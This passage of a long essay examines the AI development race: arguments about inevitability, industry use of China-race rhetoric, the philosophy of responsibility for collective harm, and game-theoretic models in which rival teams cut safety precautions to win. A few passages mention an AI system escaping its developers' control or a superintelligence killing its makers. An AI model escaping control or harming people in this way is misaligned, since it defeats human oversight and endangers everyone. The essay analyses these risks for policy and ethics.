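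Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems that then do the same, could make a small lead permanent. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns to prevent this, but they can't rule it out. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. These views make the prize uncertain but don't show that it doesn't exist.

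### The case against inevitability

Someone who doubts that China is racing may still think that advanced AI is bound to arrive. In a Guardian essay excerpted in his newsletter Obsolete, Lovely quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2019, "Technology happens because it is possible." Lovely replies that technology comes from deliberate human choices and people can shape the forces behind those choices, as they have before.

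Grace adds that the economic forces are often weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Around 1930, bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. If great economic value always led quickly to inventions, penicillin should have arrived sooner. The example is less reassuring about AI, because companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it and similar neglect is unlikely.

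Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have deliberately held back, such as human cloning. Many kinds of restraint need no treaty. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand, for example, because it isn't in their interest. Grace argues that if people understood that a certain kind of AI would probably kill its makers, that knowledge might be enough to stop most of them from building it. But this would work only if the danger were clear, and a few people who disagreed could still build it.

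Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, begins by distinguishing events that will happen eventually from those that will happen soon. Nobody would accept "I'm going to die someday" as a reason to die today. He suggests calling an event "n-inevitable" if nothing can prevent it from happening within *n* years.

He denies that superintelligence is 10-inevitable, because so few people can build it. By his count there are effectively two frontier companies, both in the same city, and each small advance costs them hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a good argument that governments could delay it. How long the delay lasted would depend on the companies just behind. If they mostly copy the leaders, as DeepSeek did after o1, slowing the leaders would slow them too. If they can make the next discovery themselves, they would soon catch up, and a law covering only the two leaders would achieve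 little.

Borretti then answers three arguments for inevitability:

- On economic value, he says that superintelligent machines would grow the economy for themselves, and people would probably not share in it.
- On China, he says that its leaders can understand the danger as well as anyone, and have no interest in destroying themselves.
- On history, he says that people can extend the same trends to several futures that exclude one another, such as superintelligent machines or human minds copied into computers.

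Borretti's answers on economic value and China assume that superintelligence would be disastrous and that others would come to agree. Someone who puts the risk of disaster at 5 percent, and expects great wealth if it is avoided, has an incentive to build it. Borretti ends by saying that human action is not inevitable, but Cohen's point about revolution applies to this too. A better reply would be that people's reasons for building superintelligence would change if they learned more about the danger or governments changed the law.

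He is more persuasive about how the belief affects people who hold it. An executive who thinks superintelligence is coming anyway will want to build it first. A security official will want to build it before China does. A safety researcher will try to make it safe, and may never consider campaigning against building it. Each of them may be acting sensibly given the belief, but together they make the belief more likely to come true.

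### Who gains from the belief

The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, argues that talk of AGI makes the present course of AI seem inevitable. If one company doesn't build AGI, the thinking goes, another will. The institute says this attracts investors and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the harm that existing AI does. Its *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race with China a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them their government's support.

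Transformer gives examples of the AI industry using the idea of a race with China to try to influence policy. According to the New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times.

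None of this shows that the belief is false, but a company's interest in the belief affects how much weight its warnings deserve. If a company would warn of a race with China whether or not one existed, its warning is hardly evidence that one exists. Aumann made a similar point about the stag hunt, where Artemis would promise to hunt stag whatever she planned to do, so her promise isn't evidence of her plan.

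Companies also disagree about what winning would involve. Anthropic's chief executive has called for tighter limits on exporting chips, so that China can't build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both cite the same race to support opposite policies, and each policy suits the company's business or its stated aims. This suggests that "the race" is too vague to settle a policy question unless the goal is clear.

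The AI Now Institute also argued that AGI was a myth that hid how shallow language models were. Its evidence dated from early 2025 or before, and AI's progress since then has made that part of its case outdated. Its argument about who benefits doesn't depend on AI being weak, and may matter more if AI is powerful.

### The reply

People who believe the race is real answer that the incentives exist whatever anyone calls them. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, limited only by money and physics. Some critics of the race story accept part of this. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, questions the idea of a finish line but says the competition with China is real.

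A country can also lose by underestimating a rival. On 1 July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. This mistake was the opposite of the one behind the missile gap, and it shows that a government that ignored every warning of a race would sometimes be wrong.

Grace's 50 percent game shows how strong this reply is, since any suspicion above 20 percent makes a side build. Telling a nervous government that the race is a story won't change its mind unless it also has good evidence about what its rival is doing.

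The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner went further in 2024, arguing that racing could make AI safer. If the United States had a comfortable lead, it could use some of that lead to work on safety, and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes that China would not attack to prevent an American victory, and that the American government would use its lead for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligent AI would have the right goals. A company or country that had raced ahead might also find it hard to know when it was far enough ahead to slow down.

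### How to tell a rhetorical race from a real one

Statements are poor evidence either way. When President Trump declared in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins, he may have been describing a race, trying to start one, or defending a policy he already favoured. The sacrifices governments make are better evidence. A country that believed the first to build AGI would rule the world should be willing to take computing power from other uses, keep its research secret and refuse to sell chips to its rival. By October 2026 neither country had done all of this.

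Observers can also check whether the rivals respond to each other. If China would build the same data centres to serve its factories whatever the United States did, the two countries are developing AI at the same time but not racing. They are racing if China builds more after each American announcement, although the announcements may then be helping to cause the race. DeepSeek released its model within months of OpenAI's o1, which suggests that companies do react to one another.

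The most informative test would be an offer to slow down together, with inspections. If a government accepted, that would suggest it was in a stag hunt, where correcting its beliefs about its rival could end the race. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because a government might turn down inspections for fear of spying.

Satellites could expose the missile gap because missiles need launch sites, which can be photographed from above. Satellites can also photograph data centres, but not the models running inside them. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. A government may therefore be able to check whether a rival is building the means to race, but not how far ahead or behind the rival is.

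## Who is responsible when no one intends the harm

If racing is a choice, some people are making it. Those who stress responsibility conclude that these people and their companies would have to answer for a disaster, even if none of them wanted one. Lack of intention isn't much of an excuse by itself, since we blame drunk drivers who hit someone without intending to. People in the race could more plausibly say that their part was too small to matter, or that someone else would have done the same anyway.

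### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson observed that many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, which makes it difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, because he thought that blaming whoever is in charge, or the organization as a whole, distorts the idea of responsibility.

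He later set out how to do this in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). People are responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped cause it, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson is strict about both excuses. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean they disliked the choices they had. Aristotle's sea captain must throw his cargo overboard or lose his ship, but he still decides which. Regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could have made the companies spend more on safety.

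An executive can be responsible for harm even if she did not foresee that a particular crew would skip a particular check. It is enough that she should have known such mistakes were likely, as they are when workers have strong incentives to finish quickly. The leaders who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could hardly say later that they had not known about the competitive pressure.

Thompson admits that even after investigators using this method have blamed everyone who deserves it, the harm may seem far greater than the individual faults combined. The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), they argue that others have been too quick to find voids. Suppose an AI disaster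 happened because one manager cut a test short, another ignored a warning, and a minister had blocked a law that would have required both to report problems. Nobody would be responsible for the whole disaster, but each of the three would be responsible for some feature of it.

### The harmless torturers

Even when it is clear who did what, each person's part may look too small to condemn. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known example in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim. Each turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but the victim ends up in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse.

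The torturers are clearly still acting wrongly, but it is harder to say why. Parfit thought that pain can get slightly worse without the victim noticing. If so, each torturer adds a little pain to a thousand people, and inflicts as much in total as he used to. Parfit had another explanation for those who reject unnoticeable pain. An act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong.

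The philosopher Jonathan Glover argued that a harm does not disappear when many people each cause a small part of it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) describes his example of 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have a lunch of 100 beans. If each bandit takes only one bean from each villager, the villagers still lose their entire lunches. Glover held each bandit responsible for the equivalent of one lunch.

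Parfit also described Each-We Dilemmas, where if each person does better by the standards of some theory about how to act, together they do worse by those same standards. The prisoner's dilemma is one for self-interested people, but unselfish people can face them too. Suppose two parents cannot communicate, and each can save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a greater harm. If both save their own child, both children suffer the greater harm. Officials who put their own citizens' safety first could likewise produce an AI race that makes everyone less safe, even if none of them is greedy or reckless.

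### Can a contribution be too small to matter?

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that in cases like these, any one person's act might make a difference. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. If the day's sales come to an exact multiple of 25, any customer who had stayed away would have saved 25 chickens. On any other day, one fewer customer would have made no difference.

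A customer who has no idea what the total will be has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens. The expected effect of buying a chicken is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. If the crate held 100, the chance would fall to 1 in 100 but the number affected would rise to 100, so the expected effect would still be one chicken.

Parfit had similarly argued that most people can ignore a one-in-a-million risk of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million risk of killing a million. AI could put even more people at risk. If an AI engineer's careless work raised the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, the expected number of deaths would be about eight.

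Kagan's calculation depends on the customer not knowing how many other people will buy chickens. If the customer knows that exactly 66 others will, his purchase makes 67, and the butcher orders two crates either way. Kagan accepts that someone who judges acts only by their consequences could not then object to the purchase. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), the philosopher Budolfson argues that real customers may be closer to this situation than Kagan assumes, because suppliers keep buffers that absorb small changes in demand.

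The torturers are a harder case, because no single turn of a switch seems to trigger anything. Kagan replies that at least one turn must change how the victim feels. The victim says he is in no pain when all the switches are off and in agony when all thousand are on, so his answer has to change somewhere, even if at first he only hesitates. Kagan therefore answers the question in his title with "I might," since any torturer could be the one who makes that turn.

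The philosopher Julia Nefsky disagrees. She thinks the boundary between more and less pain may be too vague for a single turn to cross it, as Venkatesh (2023) explains in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*. Kagan's supporters say that this leads to the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never stops a heap from being a heap, but removing them all does. Nefsky answers that everyone has to face the paradox, so it can't be used to refute her.

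Nefsky is not satisfied with Parfit's appeal to groups either. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, she asks why a torturer whose act makes no difference to the pain counts as a member of the group that causes it. The philosopher Christopher Kutz would answer that the torturer intends to do his part in a joint project. In one of Kutz's examples, one of two friends at a picnic ruins a flower bed with the blanket while the other fetches the drinks. The friend who fetched the drinks may owe the gardener an apology, but Nefsky points out that he did nothing he ought not to have done. An accountant at an AI company that caused a disaster might be in a similar position, although he would have had more warning.

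Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help bring something about without making the difference by itself. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) discusses another of Parfit's cases, in which ten thousand people each have a pint of water to add to a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. One pint gives each man at most a drop. She argues that adding it can still be real progress towards relieving their thirst, whereas some other contributions would be useless.

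How much this dispute matters for AI depends on the kind of disaster. A system either escapes its developers' control or doesn't, so Kagan's reasoning about thresholds fits well. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear is more like the torture machine, since replacing one more official with software may not leave anyone noticeably less free. Nefsky's objection is stronger there, but she doubts the usual explanations of why small contributions matter and does not conclude that people may ignore them. A company that trains one of the world's most capable AI models is not making a tiny contribution, so its better excuse is that someone else would have trained a similar model.

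### If I don't do it, someone else will

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who is offered a job in chemical weapons research. George thinks such research is wrong, but he needs the salary, and if he refuses, another chemist will take the job and may do more dangerous work. If only consequences matter, it seems George should accept. Williams objected that this reasoning does not give proper weight to George's integrity, since it requires him to set aside his deepest convictions because of what someone else would do.

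Venkatesh points out that Kagan's reasoning cannot help in George's case. George's work would make a big difference to whether the weapons exist, but his taking the job does not make them any more likely if someone else is certain to do the same work in his place.

Glover (1975) examined this excuse in his essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He accepted that an act is not wrong if it truly makes no difference. But he thought people often overlook side effects, including what he called spirals. For example, when a political party loses a few votes, it looks weaker, so more voters desert it. If George took the job, his former students might conclude that weapons research is respectable.

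A simple calculation shows how much the replaceability argument assumes. Suppose the weapons would do 1,000 units of harm and the salary would do George's family 20 units of good.

| What George expects | Harm if he accepts | Expected harm if he refuses | Harm he adds by accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally good replacement is certain to start at once | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The chance of a replacement is 99% | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
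| The replacement would also start late, which avoids 5% of the harm | 1,000 | about 940 | about 60 |
| George's acceptance also has a 4% chance of causing a second, equally harmful project | 1,040 | about 940 | about 100 |

George's 20 units of good outweigh the harm he adds only in the first two rows. A short delay or a small effect on other people is enough to defeat the argument, even when someone else would almost certainly replace him.

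Even without a delay or side effects, the chance of a replacement must exceed 1 − G/H, where G is the good the job does and H is the harm. Here that is 98 percent. If the harm were a million times greater than the good, it would be 99.9999 percent. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone therefore needs to be extraordinarily sure that others would build it just as soon and just as dangerously.

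Todd (2012) argues in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that taking a job sets off a chain of further replacements. If George takes this job, the other chemist will look for a different one. If she finds it at another weapons laboratory, George has added a chemist to the field after all.

Barnett and colleagues make the replaceability argument that if they don't automate the economy, others will. Suppose two AI companies each say this about the other, and both are right. Thompson objects that if this excuses one, it excuses both, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had nobody else done enough to produce it. By that test, both companies caused the harm, as both gunmen caused the death in Parfit's example.

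The excuse that refusing would achieve nothing is better when no one else would refuse. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) describes a case in which everyone else is determined to cause some harm and certain to succeed. One person's refusal would achieve nothing, and the fault would lie with the others. A lone engineer at a reckless company might be in that position, but companies in a stag hunt are not, since each continues partly because the others do.

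### The careful developer

Williams suggested that George's replacement might do more harm than George would. If the replacement in the second row of the table would do 10 percent more harm, refusing would lead to 1,089 units of expected harm, so George would prevent 89 units by accepting. The usual argument for a careful AI company is similar, but adds that the company can also make its rivals more careful.

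Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI as well as on whether they build it. A careful company can publish safety methods that others adopt, and detailed accounts of the risks that can help the public oversee the industry. It can also put pressure on rivals through hiring. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

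He says he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He also admits to a tension in the strategy, because being ahead gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic has handled this imperfectly but well enough, and has at times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

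Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic induces others both to join that race and to improve their safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade, because even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. He likes the recruiting tactic, but worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, and so mislead its rivals about what recruits value.

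The disagreement is partly about how much a careful company reduces risk by setting an example and how much it adds by speeding up the field. Suppose the chance of disaster would be 10 percent without the company, and its example cuts this to 8 percent. If it also speeds up the field enough to push the risk back above 10 percent, it has made things worse overall. Nobody has measured either effect. The evidence that rivals copy good practices comes largely from Amodei, who has an obvious interest in believing it, and nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic. DeepSeek's quick response to OpenAI's o1 suggests that the acceleration is real but doesn't show how large it is.

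Mowshowitz's most damaging point is that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei concedes this in a footnote, though he thinks an example set from there is less powerful. Amodei's argument therefore supports having a careful company near the front more strongly than it supports having one in the lead.

Another of Parfit's cases bears on whether a careful company shares the blame for a race it joined. X gives a man poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y then does something that saves another person's life, but also kills the poisoned man instantly and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y does nothing wrong, and that X is the real murderer, because Y would not have acted if X had not given the man the poison. A company that joined a race only because others were already running it could claim to be like Y. But if every company joined because of the others, no company is in X's position,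 and they can't all be innocent.

Amodei considers a halt undesirable as well as infeasible, because he thinks that AI will bring enormous benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first. If he is right, Anthropic was justified in joining the race, but it would still be responsible for that decision. A surgeon who recommends a risky operation for good reasons is responsible for recommending it, though she may not deserve blame if the patient dies. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that AI companies should be responsible for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI laws.

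### Executives, ministers and engineers

Thompson's conditions allow for degrees of responsibility, because some people could more easily have acted differently than others. The people most directly involved are not necessarily the most responsible. Workers on an oil rig may contribute more directly to a spill than an executive, but Thompson argues that the executive may still be one of the spill's most important causes if he neglected his duties.

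An AI engineer can refuse a task, report a fault or resign. These acts will often change little, because the company can give the work to someone else. An engineer has more power if her skills are rare, because she is harder to replace, or if she knows about a danger that her managers have missed. If she says nothing about that danger, she can't plead that she was powerless.

A chief executive decides how long to test a model and when to release it. He can require a safety check that no engineer could impose, and he has less excuse than an engineer for not knowing how the company works. His main defence is that rivals would overtake a slower company. A minister can't use domestic competition as a defence, because a law can slow all the country's companies at once. She may never have seen the system that causes a disaster, but she may have had the best chance of preventing it. Foreign competition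 and a hostile parliament would limit her, but she could still propose a law or open negotiations.

Competition can reduce even a large company's power to act alone. Venkatesh discusses the philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of the clothing industry, in which many workers suffer low pay and unsafe conditions. The factories depend on exporters, who depend on multinational companies, and each believes it can't raise its costs much. A factory that treated its workers better would lose orders to a harsher one. Young did not want to blame companies for harms they could not prevent alone, but she thought they were still obliged to help change the system.

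### Failing to organize

One owner on Alexander's polluted lake cannot keep the water clean alone, but he can call a meeting with the other owners. Some philosophers argue that people who could prevent a harm only by acting together have a duty to form a group that can do so. *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (Kahn, 2024) discusses this "collectivization duty". An AI company with such a duty would have to, for example, support laws that bind both it and its rivals, or state the terms on which it would slow down and accept inspections. It would not have to make the pointless sacrifice of stopping alone.

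The replaceability argument does not excuse neglecting this duty. If a company says its rivals would have built the same system anyway, it has given a good reason to seek an agreement with them. Organizing is also a burden, and each company may prefer to leave it to someone else, but it is usually a much smaller burden than giving up a lead.

Thompson argues that people are responsible if they know an organization's structure is likely to cause harm and have the power to change it, but don't. Because many people may have shaped that structure over many years, he recommends appointing overseers in advance, so that it is clear who should correct it. Overseers need to be independent, but the detailed knowledge they need often comes from friendships with the people they oversee. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees would face this difficulty.

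But Thompson warns against blaming only the structure. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended changes to several American agencies but deliberately blamed no individuals. One of its chairmen later said a list of names would have torn the commission apart. Critics, including relatives of the victims, thought the report had let officials escape judgement. Thompson agrees that the decision had serious drawbacks, because an account that leaves out individual responsibility gives later decision makers too little guidance.

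## A model in which rival teams cut safety to win

Blaming people for leaving a harmful structure in place makes sense only if some change to it would have helped. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to look for such changes in a race to build AI. *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and several later models build on it.

### The rules of the race

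In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

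Suppose one team has a capability of 1.5 and chooses a safety level of 0.9, which gives it a score of 0.6. A rival with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.4 scores 0.8. The less capable team wins, and there is a 60 percent chance of disaster.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. Total safety lowers a team's score by one point. If μ is 10, two teams' capabilities differ by more than three points on average, so skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. If μ is 0.5, a team at total safety can overtake any equally careful rival by giving up half its precautions.

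A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the game's Nash equilibrium.

### When no team knows how capable it is

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team could be in this position if it knew how much money and talent it had but not how hard AI is to build.

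All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, because the cut changes the result only if the best rival was ahead by less than ε. Each extra win is worth *se*, because the team gets *s* on average from winning and would have got *s*(1 − *e*) from losing to an equally safe rival. The gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.

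The cut also has a cost. The team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it now adds ε to the chance of disaster, so it loses ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ is at least *en*, the formula gives 1 or more, and every team chooses total safety.

Take μ = 2 and *e* = 1. With two teams, cutting safety by 0.01 from the maximum raises a team's chance of winning by 0.005. But the team already wins half the time, so the cut also raises its chance of causing a disaster by 0.005, which cancels the gain. The team therefore has no reason to cut safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

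With four teams, the same cut still adds 0.005 to a team's chance of winning, but the team loses only 0.0025 from the lower safety, because it would have won only a quarter of the time. Each team therefore keeps cutting until its safety is 0.5. At that level an extra win is worth only half as much, so the gain from a further cut has also fallen to 0.0025. Adding two teams has raised the risk of disaster from 0 to 1/2.

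### Why knowledge makes the race more dangerous

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. The equilibrium level of safety is *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, μ = 2 and *e* = 1, it is *x*/2.

This is an equilibrium. If the rival also sets its safety level at half its capability, its score is the other half, so its possible scores cover half the range and are twice as dense. Cutting safety by ε therefore raises a team's chance of winning by 2ε/μ, and the gain is 2ε*s*/μ. The team would have won anyway with probability *x*/μ, so the loss is ε*x*/μ. The gain and loss are equal when *s* is *x*/2.

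A weak team expects to lose, so it cuts its precautions deeply, since making its rare victories more dangerous does it little harm. A strong team has more reason to be careful, but only a team with the highest possible capability chooses total safety here, whereas every team did when none knew its capability. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3, and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

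If every capability is public, the risk depends on the gap between the two best teams. With an enmity of 1, the runner-up would abandon nearly all its precautions to avoid losing, so the leader can keep only as much safety as the size of its lead if it is to stay ahead. With two teams and μ = 2, the lead is less than one point in three-quarters of races. The average risk of disaster in those races is 5/9, so the overall risk is 5/12.

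The table gives the risk of disaster from the paper's formulas when enmity is 1.

| Teams | μ | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 2 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 4 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 18% |

When μ is 10, public knowledge is far more dangerous than private knowledge. If teams know only their own capability, the winner takes risks only when it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. If capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever its closest rival is just behind, which happens much more often. Adding teams can therefore reduce the risk when knowledge is private and μ is high, because four teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

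When both μ and enmity are low, however, making capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 0.2, the risk is 44 percent if each team knows only its own capability but 19 percent if all capabilities are public. A runner-up that doesn't much mind losing will not take large risks to win, so a leader that knows it is ahead by at least 0.2 can choose total safety. A team that knows only its own capability can't tell whether it has such a lead. The risk is lowest, at zero, when teams know no capabilities, not even their own.

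Armstrong and colleagues concluded that keeping teams' capabilities secret might sometimes help. They added that secrecy could also destroy the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, every precaution slows a team down. But a commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the website LessWrong, pointed out that a team may need some precautions just to make its AI work. The commenter is right, but this only makes the problem smaller. Once a team has taken the precautions that help it build a working AI, the rest still slow it down, and these may include the ones that would prevent a catastrophe.

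The teams also choose their safety level only once. Armstrong and colleagues describe a race to the bottom, but their mathematics gives only the outcome of that race, not the steps leading to it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that when teams choose only once, the model can't address whether one side can see what the other is doing and respond. Rivals who can respond over time may be able to restrain each other.

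Finally, teams in the model get their capability purely by chance. Real companies buy much of theirs by hiring researchers and building data centres, so they can compete by spending more as well as by cutting safety. The model also fixes the number of teams in advance, but a valuable prize might attract new companies.

### A race that the leader can lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, extended the model to allow for luck in research. In their version, two states compete, and a number *m*, called decisiveness, determines how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance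 of winning if *m* is 1, and a 99 percent chance if *m* is 50.

This changes the result about information. When capabilities are public and two states are far apart, the weaker one has little reason to take risks. If they are almost level, they may cut safety sharply to get ahead. In an example with high enmity, public information was more dangerous than private information only when *m* was above about 6. Below that, a small lead is worth too little to justify much danger. Knowing nothing remained at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability at every value of *m*.

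The atomic bomb is the best historical example of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much a little more effort would help, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast roughly when they would have a bomb. They greatly increased their spending, and later went ahead with the first test despite Teller's earlier fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, although entering the war in the meantime would have made the United States hurry anyway.

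Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the space race to show what happens when two close rivals learn how their progress compares. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The United States then sped up its work and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to race. These are selected examples, so they show that the mechanism is plausible but not how often it operates.

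Disaster becomes more likely in the model if the loser's experiments can also cause one. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, so both take fewer. A state that minds disasters less also makes its rival less careful, because the rival has to keep up.

Knowing each other's capabilities can tempt rival companies to cut safety, but it may also make it easier for them to agree not to. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model by letting companies pledge to share the winner's profits. Such a pledge can leave both the companies and society better off, and companies are often more willing to join once all capabilities are public.

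### Teams that copy whoever is winning

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that teams calculate the best strategy. In its evolutionary model, teams race in pairs over many rounds and adopt strategies that do better. Some teams are always careful, some are always careless, and others start carefully and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Careless teams work faster but may lose everything they have gained in a setback.

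Suppose the prize is worth 100 and careless teams are 1.5 times as fast. Two careful teams get 50 each on average. Two careless teams finish in two-thirds of the time, so without setbacks they would average 75 each over the same period. A careless team racing a careful one would take the whole prize, worth 150 over that period. A 50 percent chance of a setback halves a careless team's payoff in both cases. The table gives a team's average payoff, ignoring the small profits it makes along the way.

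| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Team is careful | 50 | 0 |
| Team is careless | 75 | 37.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of a setback is 70 percent, the payoffs of 75 and 37.5 fall to 45 and 22.5. A team with a careful rival now does best by being careful too, so the game becomes a stag hunt. Which game the race is therefore depends on how dangerous carelessness is.

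When the prize is close, Han and colleagues find three zones for teams with this advantage in speed:

- If the chance of a setback is below 33 percent, carelessness spreads, and teams are better off for it because they get the benefits sooner.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, carelessness spreads although everyone would do better by being careful. Regulation would help here.
- Above 78 percent, teams learn to be careful without regulation.

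The game becomes a stag hunt at a risk of 67 percent, where a careful team has no reason to turn careless while its rivals stay careful. Even so, carelessness still spreads across part of the range above that level. With more than two teams, regulation helps in a larger zone, and the zone in which teams become careful on their own disappears. One careless team is enough to beat all the careful ones, and a larger group is more likely to include a careless team.

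If the prize is far off, profits along the way matter more, and careful strategies do well. Regulators might then want to encourage more risk-taking. The rules people should want could therefore depend on how close they think powerful AI is.

These findings depend on some debatable assumptions. A careful team in the model doesn't get the prize when its careless rival has a setback, though in practice it might be the obvious company to take over. In the main version, setbacks also harm only the careless team, although Han and colleagues report that the zones for a close prize stay the same if the racers share the damage. More seriously, the model assumes that teams learn by copying each other. Companies could plausibly adopt testing practices that way, but they can't learn that way to avoid a disaster that kills everyone the first time it happens.

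### More companies and a larger disaster

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, they devote more of those resources to speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Beyond a critical number, the companies race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative.

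An invented example shows how racing to build AGI can be rational even when disaster is likely. Suppose AGI has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster, which every company counts as a loss of 100. If it goes well, the company that built it gains 100 and the others gain nothing. On average, the winner loses 20 (40 − 60) and the others lose 60. Every company would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, each would rather be the winner. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the website of her public policy school, that companies would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they were in the market, so they might as well try to win.

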